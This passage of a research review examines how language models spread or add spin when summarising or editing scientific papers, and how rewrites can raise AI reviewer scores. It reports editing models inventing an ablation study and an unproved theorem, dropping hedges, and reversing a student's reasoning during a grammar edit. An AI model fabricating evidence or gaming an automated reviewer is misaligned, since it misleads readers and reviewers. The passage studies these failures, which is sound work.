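Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a general audience. Three models, but no human readers, then rated the benefit of the treatment from these summaries alone. The models scored it 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source abstract had been spun. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries made the spin worse or merely preserved it. A faithful summary of a spun abstract will be spun too, unless the model corrects the claims that don't match the results.

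Several kinds of instruction reduced the effect. Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin cut the average gap in perceived benefit from 3.38 points to 1.94 when the label was correct, and to 2.59 when the label was the model's own earlier judgement. Asking the model to look for spin and then rate the treatment in the same answer reduced the gap most, to 1.14, which is still larger than the clinicians' gap.

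Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, with GPT-4o writing the versions without spin. The gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, possibly because GPT-4o removed the spin less thoroughly than people had. Correct labels roughly halved the gap, but the models' own labels made no difference. Telling the models to look for spin first helped less than it had on the cancer abstracts, so its success there may not carry over to other fields.

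All 22 models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better. Later work has mostly tested whether models can detect spin. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, a model classified 60 abstracts four times each and was right in 95.8% of cases. Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open models on the narrower task of deciding whether the outcome a trial reports matches the primary outcome its authors had named. A vote among three models was right 90% of the time, although always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time.

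Good detectors could help journals, because asking authors to remove spin may not be enough. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* reports a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention had no significant effect on spin in abstract conclusions. But better detection alone would not show that spin doesn't influence newer models, since it influenced earlier ones even though they could detect it.

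### Overstatement that models add themselves

A model can also add overstatement that was not in the source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion. The first is dropping the quantity or the group studied, so that a result about particular patients becomes a statement about patients in general. The other two are changing a finding from the past tense to the present and turning a description into a recommendation.

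In one trial, two specific doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses and the duration.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion by this definition. The number among the summaries was 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, depending on the instruction, 76 to 93 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 46 to 87 for DeepSeek. The Claude models came closest to the original number, with 19 to 40. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models' summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

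Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with this instruction. Setting the output's randomness to zero cut the odds by 76%.

These figures overstate how often the models said something false. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as an overgeneralisation, though many readers would barely notice. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad statements are justified, and they compared each summary with the source text, not with the evidence behind it. The loss of doses, time limits and patient groups is more concerning.

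An abstract may already overstate a paper's findings before a model rewrites it. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions, so a model that summarises only the abstract starts from one of the strongest versions of the claim. The next model to read the summary may also favour broad claims, since in *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated general scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did.

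Models sometimes drop qualifications when editing, even though editing, unlike summarising, doesn't require them to leave anything out. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a system for writing papers from traceable evidence, includes a small test on invented paragraphs with suitably cautious claims. Two models were asked to make the paragraphs more polished and compelling for a leading journal, and they strengthened the claims in all 45 cases. Rules that tied the text to the evidence greatly reduced this, but the models still removed some hedges. Asking for "compelling" text is close to asking for stronger claims, so the test is only weak evidence about ordinary copy-editing.

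In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models err in the opposite direction. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When they asked only for polishing, none of the models added qualifications that the paragraph didn't support. When they asked for a text that would hold up under peer review, GPT versions from GPT-5.5 onwards clearly added such qualifications. GPT-6-astra went furthest, softening 38% of the original claims and retracting another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 8%.

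Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's rewrites against the full papers. Its retractions mostly corrected real overstatements, but most of the qualifications they checked added nothing new for a careful reader. The models also became more cautious when asked for scientific accuracy with no mention of review, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found that asking older models for accuracy made their summaries less cautious. Whether an editing model overstates or understates a paper therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on what the author asks for.

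Caution can also raise scores. Liao and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, and that removing only the added qualifications lowered those scores. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read and thought the authors were less certain. An author who edits for an AI reviewer could end up with a paper that people like less, even without any spin.

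## Human readers judging AI-written and AI-edited abstracts

People did the rewriting in the trials of language editing and spin. Researchers have since shown human readers abstracts that a language model wrote or edited. Abstracts suit these experiments because a person can judge several in an hour, and reviewers usually read them first. But someone who sees only the abstract cannot check it against the paper, so the experiments measure how people judge a description of research, and only indirectly how they judge the research itself.

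### An imaginary conference with real payments

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, simulated the submission process of a hypothetical conference. They picked 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each from about 1,000 words of extracts. They recruited 297 people online, mostly students with a background in computer science, to play the authors. Each author edited three abstracts and could see the matching extracts while editing. Some authors received the published abstracts and others received GPT-4o's, and the researchers told about half of each group which kind they had. The editing tool disabled copying to make it harder for authors to have a model do the editing.

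Authors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if reviewers accepted an abstract picked at random from their three. The 159 reviewers were mostly graduate students, and nine in ten had published a paper or had one in progress. Most earned $25 for judging 20 abstracts, plus $8 if their rating of a randomly picked abstract came within ten points of the median rating from its three reviewers.

Three reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, without knowing who had written the draft. An abstract passed if at least two reviewers accepted it. The table gives the amount of editing as the number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the final version.

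| Draft given to the author | Author told the source? | Abstracts | Average editing (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 225 | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 219 | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | No | 225 | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written | Yes | 222 | 211 | 77.3% |

Reviewers accepted abstracts that began as AI drafts about as often as those that began as human drafts. When authors did not know the source, the acceptance rates differed by 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the abstracts are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 points in favour of the human drafts to 6 points in favour of the AI drafts.

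After the authors edited the AI drafts, Pangram's detector still labelled about four in five of them as AI-generated. Authors who did not know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI drafts than in the human ones, and rated the AI drafts easier to read (73 against 68 out of 100). Authors with doctorates, however, edited the AI drafts more than the human ones.

### Did more editing help?

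Reviewers were more likely to accept abstracts that authors had edited more, and Hazra and colleagues conclude that the editing caused the higher acceptance. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of sources because authors weren't randomly assigned to edit a lot or a little, and conscientious authors may both edit more and write better.

The scoring rule may also account for some of the link between editing and acceptance, at least in the human-written groups. Reviewers moved a slider from 0 to 100, where 50 meant that the two abstracts were equally good, and only a score above 50 counted as an acceptance. If an author left a published abstract unchanged, reviewers would have compared two identical texts, and the correct rating of 50 would have counted as a rejection.

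Authors who knew that a model had written their drafts had a slightly higher acceptance rate than those who did not (77.3% against 70.6%, p = 0.08). Hazra and colleagues suggest that knowing the source led to more effective editing. They also conclude that authors edited AI drafts more when they knew the source, but in their own figures the amount of editing fell from 245 characters to 211, a difference within the range of chance. More editing therefore cannot explain the higher acceptance rate, which must be due to either better-chosen edits or chance.

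Acceptance in this trial also differs from acceptance at a conference because reviewers judged the abstract rather than the research. They answered whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice" to the research idea, on a scale whose ends also mentioned being worse or better than the original. The bonus for agreeing with other reviewers may have encouraged safe answers. The trial is decent evidence that a lightly edited AI abstract can pass as a competent description of a paper, but it did not test whether such an abstract makes the paper look better.

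### How the texts differed

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed the keystrokes from this trial in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They excluded 22 sessions in which authors seemed to have used AI, leaving 869. A program scored each abstract on several features of its prose, and three of these features distinguished the AI drafts from the human ones.

Agency is how clearly sentences show who does what. For example, the program counts passive verbs and checks whether the grammatical subject is a real actor. "We tested the method on two photo datasets" scores well, while "Testing of the method was performed on two photo datasets" scores poorly.

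Structure measures how soon a reader reaches the subject and main verb, and how close the verb is to its subject and object. A sentence with a long opening clause scores poorly even if all its words are simple.

Coherence is how well the sentences connect. Abstracts score higher when neighbouring sentences share words or subjects and when new information comes late in a sentence. After "The method gives extra weight to difficult images", for example, "This weighting raises accuracy" is more coherent by this measure than "Accuracy rises".

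The scores below are averages of standardised counts, so zero is roughly typical and higher is better.

| Measure | AI draft | Human draft | AI draft after editing | Human draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.10 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| Structure | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Coherence | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

GPT-4o wrote clearer individual sentences than the researchers had, but connected them less well. Editing narrowed the gaps a little, but all three remained statistically significant. The gap in agency narrowed because editing made the AI drafts worse in that respect. Editing also made those drafts more economical, with fewer filler words and fewer verbs turned into nouns. The AI and human drafts did not differ on what Da Silva and colleagues call framing, which refers only to where an abstract places its context and main claim.

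Reviewers accepted both kinds of abstract at similar rates, so these differences may be too small to matter to readers, or the strengths and weaknesses may cancel out. The measures are also only proxies. A program that rewards repeated words can give a high coherence score to an abstract whose argument makes no sense.

Among authors with at least a master's degree, the share of edits that restructured whole sentences or more fell from 38% to 22% when they knew that a model had written the draft. The share that swapped one wording for another rose from 23% to 41%. This might be the better-chosen editing that the acceptance rates suggest, but nobody has tested the connection.

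Da Silva and colleagues also had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, edit all 90 original drafts. With general instructions, the models made the prose more economical. When given a list of the measures to aim for, they also improved agency and structure. Neither kind of instruction improved coherence. The most coherent drafts became less coherent, though some of that decline would be expected from any rewording of unusually good texts.

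### Telling readers who wrote what

Hazra's reviewers never learned the source of a draft, but in *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) told some of their readers the source. The 69 readers had training in machine learning or statistics, and more than 80% had a doctorate or equivalent. The abstracts came from 150 machine-learning papers that predate ChatGPT. For each paper, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B edited the original abstract and wrote a new one from the rest of the paper.

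For each of three papers, participants rated one version of the abstract, then saw all three versions and chose a favourite. One group knew which version was which, while the other had to guess. The guessing group did no better than chance, with 35 correct answers out of 98. Of the 33 abstracts that the model had written from scratch, they identified three and attributed 20 to a human author.

Overall, participants chose the AI-edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others a little over a quarter of the time. The preference came from readers who knew the sources, who chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time. Readers who had to guess the sources showed no significant preference. Based on the published percentages, this group chose the AI-edited version about 34% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random choice. The label "edited by a model" seems to have attracted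 readers more than the edited text did.

The ratings also differed between the groups. Participants agreed or disagreed with 18 statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and Akpinar and colleagues combined the answers into five scores. The table gives the averages for trust and clarity.

| Version | Trust, source hidden | Trust, source known | Clarity, source hidden | Clarity, source known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
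| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in every version, but the evidence for the fully AI-written one is poor. Trust in that version rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. They base their conclusion on the second figure being significantly above zero and the first not, which doesn't test whether the two differ. The increases for the human-written and AI-edited abstracts are large enough to take seriously, though the sample is small.

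Most earlier studies found that disclosing AI use does harm. Akpinar and colleagues cite 13 experiments in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning of their AI use, and another study in which readers rated identical texts much higher when they were labelled "Human". They suggest that their own participants were unusual because many regard disclosure as good professional practice. Judging by their written comments, readers who did not know the source also spent effort looking for signs of AI, while those who knew it paid more attention to the content.

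The design may also matter, because disclosure in this experiment included telling readers when an abstract was human-written, and trust in those abstracts rose by 0.40. A reviewer who sees an AI-use statement on one submission isn't told that the others were written by humans. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether disclosing the use of a model would help or hurt an author.

Suspicion of AI use could hurt authors even when nobody discloses any. Akpinar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which peer reviewers often misjudged whether a submission had used AI and found the work less credible when they suspected it had. In their own experiment, some readers took awkward English or complicated phrases in human-written abstracts as signs of AI writing. However, readers' trust did not vary significantly with what they believed about the source. They rated abstracts they thought were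 human-written as somewhat more engaging and concise, but they may have guessed that a person wrote an abstract because they liked it.

### Whole papers before and after a rewrite

In at least one experiment, experts saw full papers before and after a model rewrote them. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that repeatedly revises a paper, guided by an AI reviewer. The reviewer scores each draft on more than 60 questions, which the system selected because the answers helped predict how often papers were later cited. Some questions are about clarity, and others are about the importance of the problem or the strength of the contribution. The papers came from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences.

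The researchers then showed 364 pairs of original and revised papers to people who had a relevant doctorate or were working towards one. Three people judged each pair, without knowing which version was which, and chose the one of higher quality. All three preferred the revised version in 174 pairs and two of the three did in another 113, so a majority preferred the revision in 79% of pairs. A majority vote makes the preference look stronger than it is for a single reader. About 74% of the 1,092 individual votes went to the revision. The confidence interval Zhao and colleagues report, 70% to 79%, is centred on this lower figure.

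This is a much clearer preference than Akpinar's uninformed readers showed. Full papers give an editor more to improve, and this system could make up to 120 attempts with stronger models, whereas Llama rewrote each abstract once. But the result doesn't measure how much better readers thought the revised papers were. Two versions of the same paper share their experiments, so a reader who has to choose between them will mostly decide on the writing, and could prefer the clearer version every time but still give both the same score.

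The revisions may also have changed more than the writing. The system blocked edits to tables, and its instructions prohibited changes to experimental results, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a revision could still have misdescribed a method. Readers might have preferred some revisions for making the contribution sound bigger. Nobody has reported checking the preferred versions for claims the evidence didn't support.

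Other research on rewriting whole papers has mostly relied on AI reviewers. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), for example, had a model revise 984 papers in response to AI reviews and measured the effect with AI scores. No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with human reviewers, each of whom would read one version of a full paper and fill in a normal review form without knowing that another version exists. The economics trial came closest, but people edited the papers, and the judges spent only a few minutes on each one.

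Such an experiment would be feasible. If the difference between two independent ratings of a paper has a standard deviation of about 2 points, as the ICLR ratings suggest, about 200 papers with one review of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.4 points. That is 400 reviews, fewer than half the judgements Zhao and colleagues collected, although a proper review takes far longer than choosing between two versions.

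## One automated rewrite of a whole machine-learning paper

AI reviewers can review two versions of a full paper faster and more cheaply than human experts can. Baumann and colleagues used them to test the kind of rewriting that takes the least effort, in which an author gives an editing model the whole paper once and submits the result without anyone checking it. They call this practice paper laundering and define it as cosmetic rewriting that raises AI review scores without improving the science.

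### Sixty papers, rewritten once

The researchers picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had AI reviewers score them. An editing model then received each paper's source file and its AI review, including the score, and rewrote the whole paper. AI reviewers then scored the new version. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

The experiment used four instructions, two editing models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three AI reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), giving 24 combinations. All four instructions were to raise the score by responding to the review, while keeping the original figures and tables and roughly the same length. One also called for wording that would sway an AI reviewer. The other three differ mostly in phrasing, so their results show that the exact wording matters little, but they don't cover a range of different requests.

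The overall rating rose by an average of 0.45 points on the 1 to 10 scale. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination, and every reviewer raised more scores than it lowered. In a later comparison, Yang and colleagues got smaller gains of 0.33 and 0.25 points from a single rewrite of this kind.

Because the papers were a random sample, luck in the first round of scoring should not have biased the average. Other experiments are weaker on this point, including *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated scientific publishing with AI authors and AI reviewers and used 2026 models in its revised version. When a model revised human-written papers in response to AI reviews, three AI reviewers raised their average scores by 0.26 to 0.30 points. But the researchers had chosen papers that all three reviewers scored below 6. Some of those low scores were probably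 bad luck and would have risen on a second review without any edits.

Li and colleagues also ran a simpler check, closer to ordinary copy-editing, in which a model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph and kept their content, including the reported results. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the simulation's acceptance threshold of 6. They call the check descriptive and don't state which AI reviewer gave the scores. The gain is a little over half of what a full rewrite achieved in the other experiment, so wording alone may account for a good part of the full rewrite's gain, although the two experiments used different papers and reviewers.

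### What 0.45 points is worth near the threshold

The AI reviewers could give scores in steps of a tenth. A gain of 0.45 points is less than a quarter of the distance from 4 (just below the acceptance threshold) to 6 (just above it). It would raise a paper from 5.7 to just above 6, but a paper that started at 3 would still be a clear reject.

ICLR's real 2026 form has no score between 4 and 6. For the average to rise by 0.45, about two reviews in nine would have to go up by one level while the rest stayed the same. If a language model wrote one of a paper's four reviews, the rewrite would usually leave the paper's average unchanged and occasionally raise it by half a point. Kitch and Shah's model suggests that such a rise would often matter, though it can only help papers that were heading for rejection.

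An earlier draft of the laundering study apparently estimated that a gain of 0.28 points corresponded to a 7.3-percentage-point higher predicted chance of acceptance. Baumann and colleagues print an AI review of that draft in an appendix, and the review cites this estimate and criticizes the draft for barely explaining the calculation. The published paper doesn't give the figure.

The rewrite mainly helps authors who use it when others don't. Places at ICLR are limited, so if everyone ran the same rewrite, the score needed for acceptance would rise too.

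### What the editing model changed

Baumann and colleagues counted the words that the editing model added and removed. In an average paper, it added 52 hedges and removed 29. It also added 34 emphasis words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. They report these differences as increases of 78% and 45%, but the percentages compare additions with removals, so the rewritten papers did not contain 78% more hedges. Over nine pages, each page gained a net two or three hedges and about one emphasis word.

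The instructions encouraged both more hedging and more emphasis, because the model had to maximise the score and also keep claims within what the evidence supported. A rewrite of the invented image study might say that the results "suggest a robust gain that may extend to other photo datasets". Despite the two hedges, "robust" is wrong, because the gain on the second dataset could easily be luck. Word counts miss this kind of error, and they also include "significantly" as emphasis even where the word reports a statistical test.

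The researchers therefore read the changes in five papers chosen at random from those whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most changes were stylistic. The abstracts sounded more confident, the introductions claimed more contributions, and the conclusions made the results sound more relevant.

Some changes went much further. The model added an ablation study (an experiment that varies parts of a method to see which ones matter) with invented accuracy figures to one paper, and a new theorem without a proof to another. It also added interpretations that had no basis in the experiments. A more sensible addition was a section on societal impact in a paper about making undetectable deepfakes.

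For some of these papers, the rewrite changed the evidence as well as the presentation, so the experiment compared *S*(*E*, *P*) with *S*(*E′*, *P′*) instead of *S*(*E*, *P′*). The instructions made this likely by asking the model to add missing content and deepen the experimental analysis. A model that cannot run experiments can only reinterpret the existing results or make up new ones. Telling it to keep the original tables doesn't stop it from adding invented numbers elsewhere.

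Five papers are too few to estimate how often this happened. All five had large gains, so they cannot show whether invented content raised scores. If invented content was equally common in papers whose scores stayed the same, it may have contributed little to the average gain.

Hatzel and colleagues also criticise the laundering study's instructions for inviting more than cosmetic changes. In their own experiment, a single open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited computational linguistics papers for up to ten rounds. One of their instructions was similar to those in the laundering study but left out the parts that encouraged deeper changes. Another allowed only cosmetic edits. As a control, the model scored the unedited papers again.

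| Treatment of the papers | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing, only scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Instruction similar to the laundering study's | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

Only the cosmetic edits raised scores by the researchers' strict standard (p < 0.001), and the effect was small. Oddly, the stricter instruction worked better, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Letting the model invent evidence raised 36% of scores and lowered 28%, so it did not produce a larger gain. However, the model seldom fabricated results and mostly added detail about methods.

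These results come from a smaller model and a different venue, so they don't refute the 0.45-point gain. But they suggest that a rewrite can raise AI scores without fabricated content. In the control, more than half of the unedited papers received a different score the second time, which is a useful warning for authors who test their own papers this way.

### Changes of meaning that nobody requested

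An editing model can change what a text means even when it isn't told to raise a score. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the original essays and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some instructions asked for a general revision, while others allowed only necessary corrections or only grammar edits.

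The researchers compared the drafts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. By this measure, the students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models changed the essays more and pushed them in a common direction, even when the instruction allowed only minimal edits or grammar corrections.

One student concluded that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", dropped "perhaps", and still concluded that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed from it. A similar error in a paper's discussion section would not change any of the paper's tables.

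The experiment probably overstates the risk for a scientist who only wants grammar corrected. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't count how many conclusions changed. The expert feedback also covered content, which conflicts with an instruction to correct only grammar. All three models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families. Still, an author who asks a model for light edits should check whether it changed any claims, as well as checking the English.

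### Do models prefer their own writing?

In the laundering experiment, scores from the GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's. Both editing models were also GPT models, and Baumann and colleagues link the difference to earlier evidence that language models favour their own text.

The experiment cannot confirm that explanation, because no Claude model edited any papers. GPT reviewers may respond more strongly to rewriting by any model. GPT-5.4's edits were also more effective than GPT-5.1's when Claude was the reviewer, which self-preference cannot explain. A better test would have GPT and Claude each rewrite the same papers, then check whether each reviewer gave a larger bonus to its own family's versions.

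Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether model reviewers mainly favour papers written by their own family. They had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The models predicted experimental results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the improvements at those in the matching human papers. GPT-5.5 scored the AI-written papers 0.33 points higher than the human ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.17 higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14 higher. If reviewers mainly favoured their own family, DeepSeek should have had the largest gap, but its gap was about half of GPT-5.5's. A general preference for AI-written papers fits these scores better.

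People did not share this preference. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science judged the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper. They chose the human-written paper 57% of the time, chose the AI-written one 33% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. Choosing the most extreme pairs exaggerates the disagreement. The annotators also read the papers without figures or references, which may have affected their choices.

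The AI reviewers may have been reacting to something other than style, since the papers in each pair presented different ideas. For example, they scored papers about the failures and risks of AI systems 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers about new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. The consistently positive tone of the AI-written papers may also have helped them. An editing model could raise a paper's score in the same way by making it more upbeat.

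### Rewritten papers became more alike

Rewriting also made the 60 papers more similar to one another. Baumann and colleagues computed embeddings of the abstracts and introductions and compared the papers in pairs. On a measure where identical texts score 1, the average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, an increase of 6.5%.

They report this for 6,903 pairs, which is the number 118 papers would make, but 60 papers make only 1,770. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the reported significance test deserves little weight, though the averages may still be correct.

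Papers are likely to become somewhat more alike when two closely related models edit all of them under similar instructions. A wider range of models might produce more varied papers, but the variety would probably still be limited, since models from three companies shifted the student essays in much the same direction.

Baumann and colleagues worry that automated reviewing would push authors toward whatever style the AI reviewers reward, which would disadvantage unconventional research. They found that rewriting by these models makes papers more alike, but they didn't show that the similarity caused the higher scores. One could test this by checking whether the papers that moved closest to the others also had the largest score gains.

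### Are the rewritten papers better?

The rewritten papers may deserve their higher scores. The editing model responded to specific criticisms, and many of its changes could have helped readers. In the APRES experiment, people also tended to prefer model-revised papers, although that system made many attempts at each paper.

Li and colleagues checked whether such revisions fix real problems. For 22 papers, they collected the criticisms that appeared in the AI reviews of the original but not in those of the revised version. They set aside 56 that rewording could not resolve, such as requests for new baselines. Annotators found that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174, or 47%.

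This supports the objection to some extent, because rewriting dealt with many complaints. But the remaining 93 criticisms also disappeared from the reviews, though the revisions had not addressed them. AI reviewers raise different points each time, so some of these probably disappeared by chance, and a shorter list of complaints is poor evidence that a paper has improved.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable and correct their grammar. But they object that laundering involves no human oversight or new experiments and aims to please the reviewer. Authors are responsible for everything they submit, so those who don't check the text risk plagiarism or misconduct. Baumann and colleagues also argue that even if papers became clearer, their growing similarity would still harm the field.

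The warning about misconduct is fair, given the invented ablation study. However, it is mainly a reason to check the rewrite, and a careful author could delete the inventions and keep the clearer prose. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.45-point gain would remain without the inventions. The point about similarity concerns the whole field and doesn't show that any particular paper received an undeserved score.

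The reply would be stronger if human experts had judged the 60 rewritten papers. If the experts saw no improvement, the higher AI scores would look like a flaw in the AI reviewers. If the experts also gave higher scores, someone would still need to check for invented content, because experts can miss fabricated results too.

### How well AI scores track human judgement

A higher AI score matters less to science if AI scores are a poor guide to what experts think of a paper. On the 60 original papers, the correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-5.1 did somewhat better (0.26) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.12).

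The human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other. An AI score predicted a human reviewer's score about as well as another human's score did. The low agreement between AI and human scores therefore reflects disagreement between people as much as it reflects the AI reviewers.

Li and colleagues report much higher correlations with human scores, from 0.40 to 0.59 depending on the model. But half of their 100 test papers were accepted and half were rejected, and none scored between 4 and 6. Leaving out borderline papers makes it easier to tell good papers from bad ones, and a gain of half a point matters most for borderline papers.

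Hatzel and colleagues also found that AI scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores did with each other, although their measure favoured the AI by comparing it with the closest human review. But even the best combination of model and instruction missed the average human score by 0.65 points on a 1 to 5 scale, only slightly better than the 0.68 points by which always answering 2.5 would have missed it.

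Baumann and colleagues also measured how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for the 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. They used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The average human score had an AUC of 0.82, and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.71.

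Part of this gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more reviews removes more noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUC was 0.80 for human scores and 0.75 for AI scores. Human scores also have an unfair advantage, because area chairs base their decisions on the reviews and may discount those that look machine-written. The AUC measures agreement with the conference's decision, not the quality of the research.

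AI reviewers agree with each other more than human reviewers do. The scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude had a correlation of 0.49, more than three times that between human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues argue that this makes AI reviewers' errors more dangerous, because they tend to make the same mistakes, while the mistakes of independent human reviewers partly cancel out. Adding a second AI reviewer from another company would probably not remove the gain from rewriting, since Claude also raised its scores for papers that GPT models had rewritten.

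## Rewriting only the abstract

The full rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested sometimes contained invented evidence, so wording alone may not explain their higher scores. Changing only the abstract avoids most of this problem, because the methods, results and figures stay unchanged and a reviewer with the whole paper can check the new abstract against them.

An Oxford-led team published an experiment of this kind in June 2026, using 100 papers. Forty were human-written papers rejected by ICLR 2025, and 40 were AI-generated papers rejected by Agents4Science 2025, a conference with AI reviewers. The other 20 were medical papers accepted by *Nature Communications*. In the conference papers, the abstract made up about 3.5% of the text.

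Two small models, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the abstracts. In the main tests, each model also reviewed the papers whose abstracts it had rewritten and gave every version eight overall ratings from 1 to 10.

### Three kinds of new abstract

The team tried three kinds of rewrite. The examples below apply them to the invented study of image classifiers, whose original abstract might read "The weighting improves accuracy by 1.2 points on average over two photo datasets".

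| Kind of rewrite | What the model could change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Words and sentence structure | "Averaged over two photo datasets, the weighting raises accuracy by 1.2 points" |
| Fresh summary | Anything consistent with a summary of the full paper | "Giving extra weight to difficult pictures, as others have done for text, adds 2.1 and 0.3 points on two photo datasets" |
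| Stronger claims | Emphasis on novelty and importance, with fewer hedges | "We introduce the first such weighting for images and show that it raises accuracy across datasets" |

The team calls the last kind overclaiming, although it told the model not to exaggerate or invent results. For each kind of rewrite, it kept the version that an AI reviewer scored highest.

Let *x* be the original paper and *x′* the same paper with a new abstract. Let *V* be an expert's judgement of the paper's scientific merit and *f* the AI reviewer's score. The team was looking for edits with

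*V*(*x′*) ≈ *V*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) ≫ *f*(*x*),

meaning that an expert would think about as well of the research as before, while the AI reviewer would score it much higher.

The team measured only *f* and assumed that *V* stayed constant because the rest of the paper was the same. The research itself didn't change, but experts' opinions of it can. The economists in the language-editing trial rated the same research higher after an edit, and many of the Japanese physicians marked down overstated conclusions. A new abstract might therefore have raised or lowered a real expert's rating.

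### How many papers gained

AI ratings rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the 80 rejected papers, counting the best of the three rewrites for each paper. Fresh summaries succeeded most often. Each new abstract took about five minutes to prepare and cost around $1.

Scores rose significantly for more than 50% of the papers that the AI reviewer had first rated as clear rejects, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Some of this gap may be regression to the mean, since unusually low first scores tend to be followed by higher ones.

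The effect was weaker for the *Nature Communications* papers, for which the team used only fresh summaries. Ratings rose significantly for four of the 20 papers with Gemini and for one with GPT. At the 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one false success in 20 papers on average, which matches the GPT result. Four successes would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, so the Gemini effect is probably real. The team suggests the abstract mattered less because it made up only 1.5% of these longer papers, but the papers also came from another field, had already been accepted, and were scored under a journal's criteria.

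The team also tested the new abstracts on larger models from the same company, on models from the other company, and with different review instructions. Success rates generally fell, but some of the abstracts still worked, so an author wouldn't need to know exactly which model a reviewer uses.

### What luck alone would produce

A success rate means little without knowing how many papers' scores would rise if the edits did nothing. In the experiment by Hatzel and colleagues, the scores of unedited papers rose 27% of the time. When they ran the same review three times, 37% of papers received at least one score that differed from the others.

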